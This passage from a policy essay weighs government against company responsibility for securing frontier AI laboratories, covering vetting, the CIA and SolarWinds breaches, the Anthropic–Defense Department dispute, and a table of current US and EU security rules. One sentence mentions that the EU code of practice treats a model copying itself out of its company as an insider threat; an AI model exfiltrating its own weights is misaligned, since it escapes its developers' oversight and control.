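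Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He argued that only the government can vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of the NSA. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would lead a national project to build AI more capable than people, with a few hundred core researchers working in a secure facility. He thought the companies might remain private, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do while building weapons for the Defense Department.

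The task force, Nevo and Aschenbrenner agree that companies can't reach the highest security level alone, but they differ on who should be in charge. Under the SL5 standard, the company decides when to activate the protection and may ask the government for help. Nevo wants the state to build tools and facilities now, but leaves open whether it should later require companies to use them. Aschenbrenner expects the state to direct the work. His case depends heavily on his forecast that AI will soon decide the balance of military power, but better vetting and threat intelligence would be useful even if that forecast is wrong.

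Thiergart also proposes rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. These rewards would make security less of a competitive handicap without giving officials a say in research.

### Objections to state protection

Critics of state involvement worry about who makes the decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the "securitisation" of AI, in which governments treat AI as a threat so urgent that a small group can make decisions about it outside ordinary politics. Its main example is an American executive order of June 2026, which invites companies to show the government certain models before anyone else sees them. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly. By contrast, the European Union's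 AI Act publicly sets out when officials may demand information about a model or test it.

Defenders of state protection can reply that a government can protect a laboratory without keeping its criteria secret. The American government publishes the 13 guidelines it uses for security clearances while keeping individual files private, and it could also publish its conditions for protecting a laboratory. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to undisclosed terms. It recommends shared standards that would also help companies resist pressure from officials.

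Governments also have a poor record of keeping their own secrets. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software and used it to enter the Treasury and several other departments. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the attack. The CIA suffered a worse loss in 2016, when the software engineer Joshua Schulte copied many of its hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal CIA review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper estimate is 17 times the size of the trillion-parameter weights file in the earlier calculation.

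The review found that staff shared administrators' passwords, that the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives, and that it had not compartmentalised its most sensitive hacking tools. It added that the agency might never have learned of the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the files. Strict vetting and an isolated network are not enough without the ordinary controls that a company can introduce for itself.

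These failures do not show that companies would do better against the same attackers. SolarWinds was a private company, and the hackers reached many businesses through the same update. The lesson is that the state should supply what companies lack, such as intelligence and investigators, without necessarily taking over their networks. Keeping every laboratory's most valuable models in a few government data centres would also give attackers fewer targets, with more to gain from each.

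Clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, and the industrial security programme would exclude foreign laboratories. A British company cannot hold an American facility clearance. It can get a clearance from the British government and receive American secrets under an agreement between the two countries, but only for projects that both governments support. RUSI warns that sudden American restrictions will encourage allies to build their own models or use open ones from China. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users and foreign employees gave allies a reason to do so.

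The vetting used at nuclear power plants is an alternative to clearances. Nevo cites the plants' regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a precedent for special employment rules. Before someone may work unescorted in the protected part of an American plant, the private operator investigates their background, assesses them psychologically and has the FBI check their fingerprints. The worker needs neither a clearance nor American citizenship. Congress could give laboratories similar powers for the few posts that control model weights. But a fingerprint check finds only a criminal record, so it would not expose a planted researcher with a clean past. Officials would still have to share what they knew about such a person with the laboratory.

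The last objection is that a state protecting a laboratory may end up controlling it. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little power to refuse requests that are officially voluntary. Refusing would be harder still if the same government also supplied the company's data centre, staff vetting and warnings about spies.

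Supporters can answer that the government already had this power. It used purchasing rules and export controls in these disputes and needed no role in Anthropic's security, so refusing security help would not have protected the company. But this answer is stronger for some kinds of help than for others. A laboratory can act on a warning about a spy and still refuse the government's next request, but it can't easily move its best model out of a government building. The risk of state control is therefore a good reason to start with intelligence, vetting and test attacks, and to put any government-owned data centre under a law that limits what officials may demand of its users.

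### What the rules require now

No American or European law requires a laboratory to get security clearances for the staff who do its ordinary research or to reach a particular RAND security level. Several rules do mention insiders or access to weights, including two in the American defence authorisation act for 2026. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders security requirements for the Defense Department's AI contractors, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign states.

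| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires on insiders and access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | A security goal that covers "insider threats"; background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
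| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow practices to stop "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" of unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Broadly the same as SB 53, after amendments | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Section 1513 | Companies that develop or host AI for the Defense Department | Follow a security framework that must cover theft and "insider threat risks" | Law since December 2025; no deadline for the framework |
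| Section 6601 | The NSA | Publish guidance on "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries" | Law since December 2025; companies take part voluntarily |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; not legally enforceable |

The European code is the most specific about staff. It also treats a model that might copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. Meta declined to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's general duty to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but may show compliance in another way.

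SB 53 gives companies more freedom, since it does not limit how many people may access the weights or specify who must approve a copy. A developer could comply by promising little and doing what it promised, although its customers and critics could read those commitments. The security provision covers only unreleased weights, so a company could comply while leaving its research insights open to every employee.

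Section 1513 could reach further than the industrial security programme. It covers any AI system the Defense Department acquires, whether or not the work is classified, including the system's weights, source code and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop it. If the department buys a version of a laboratory's main commercial model, the requirements could apply to the research behind that model. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of the government's own national security networks.

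The section also limits the defence secretary, who must tailor the requirements narrowly and weigh their benefits against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. Its reference to insider threats concerns the department's own workforce, so officials will have to decide how far to extend it to contractors' staff. Progress may also be slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that an update to Congress was due by 16 June 2026, and that the department's existing cybersecurity scheme for contractors began with a law for the 2020 financial year but was not finalised until autumn 2025.

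Congress has not yet added to these duties. The House has passed a defence bill for 2027, which would also extend the law on sharing information about cyberattacks to 2035, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain in mid-November. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still seeking to add chip export controls to it.

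Members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a safety framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a Republican president can veto what they pass.
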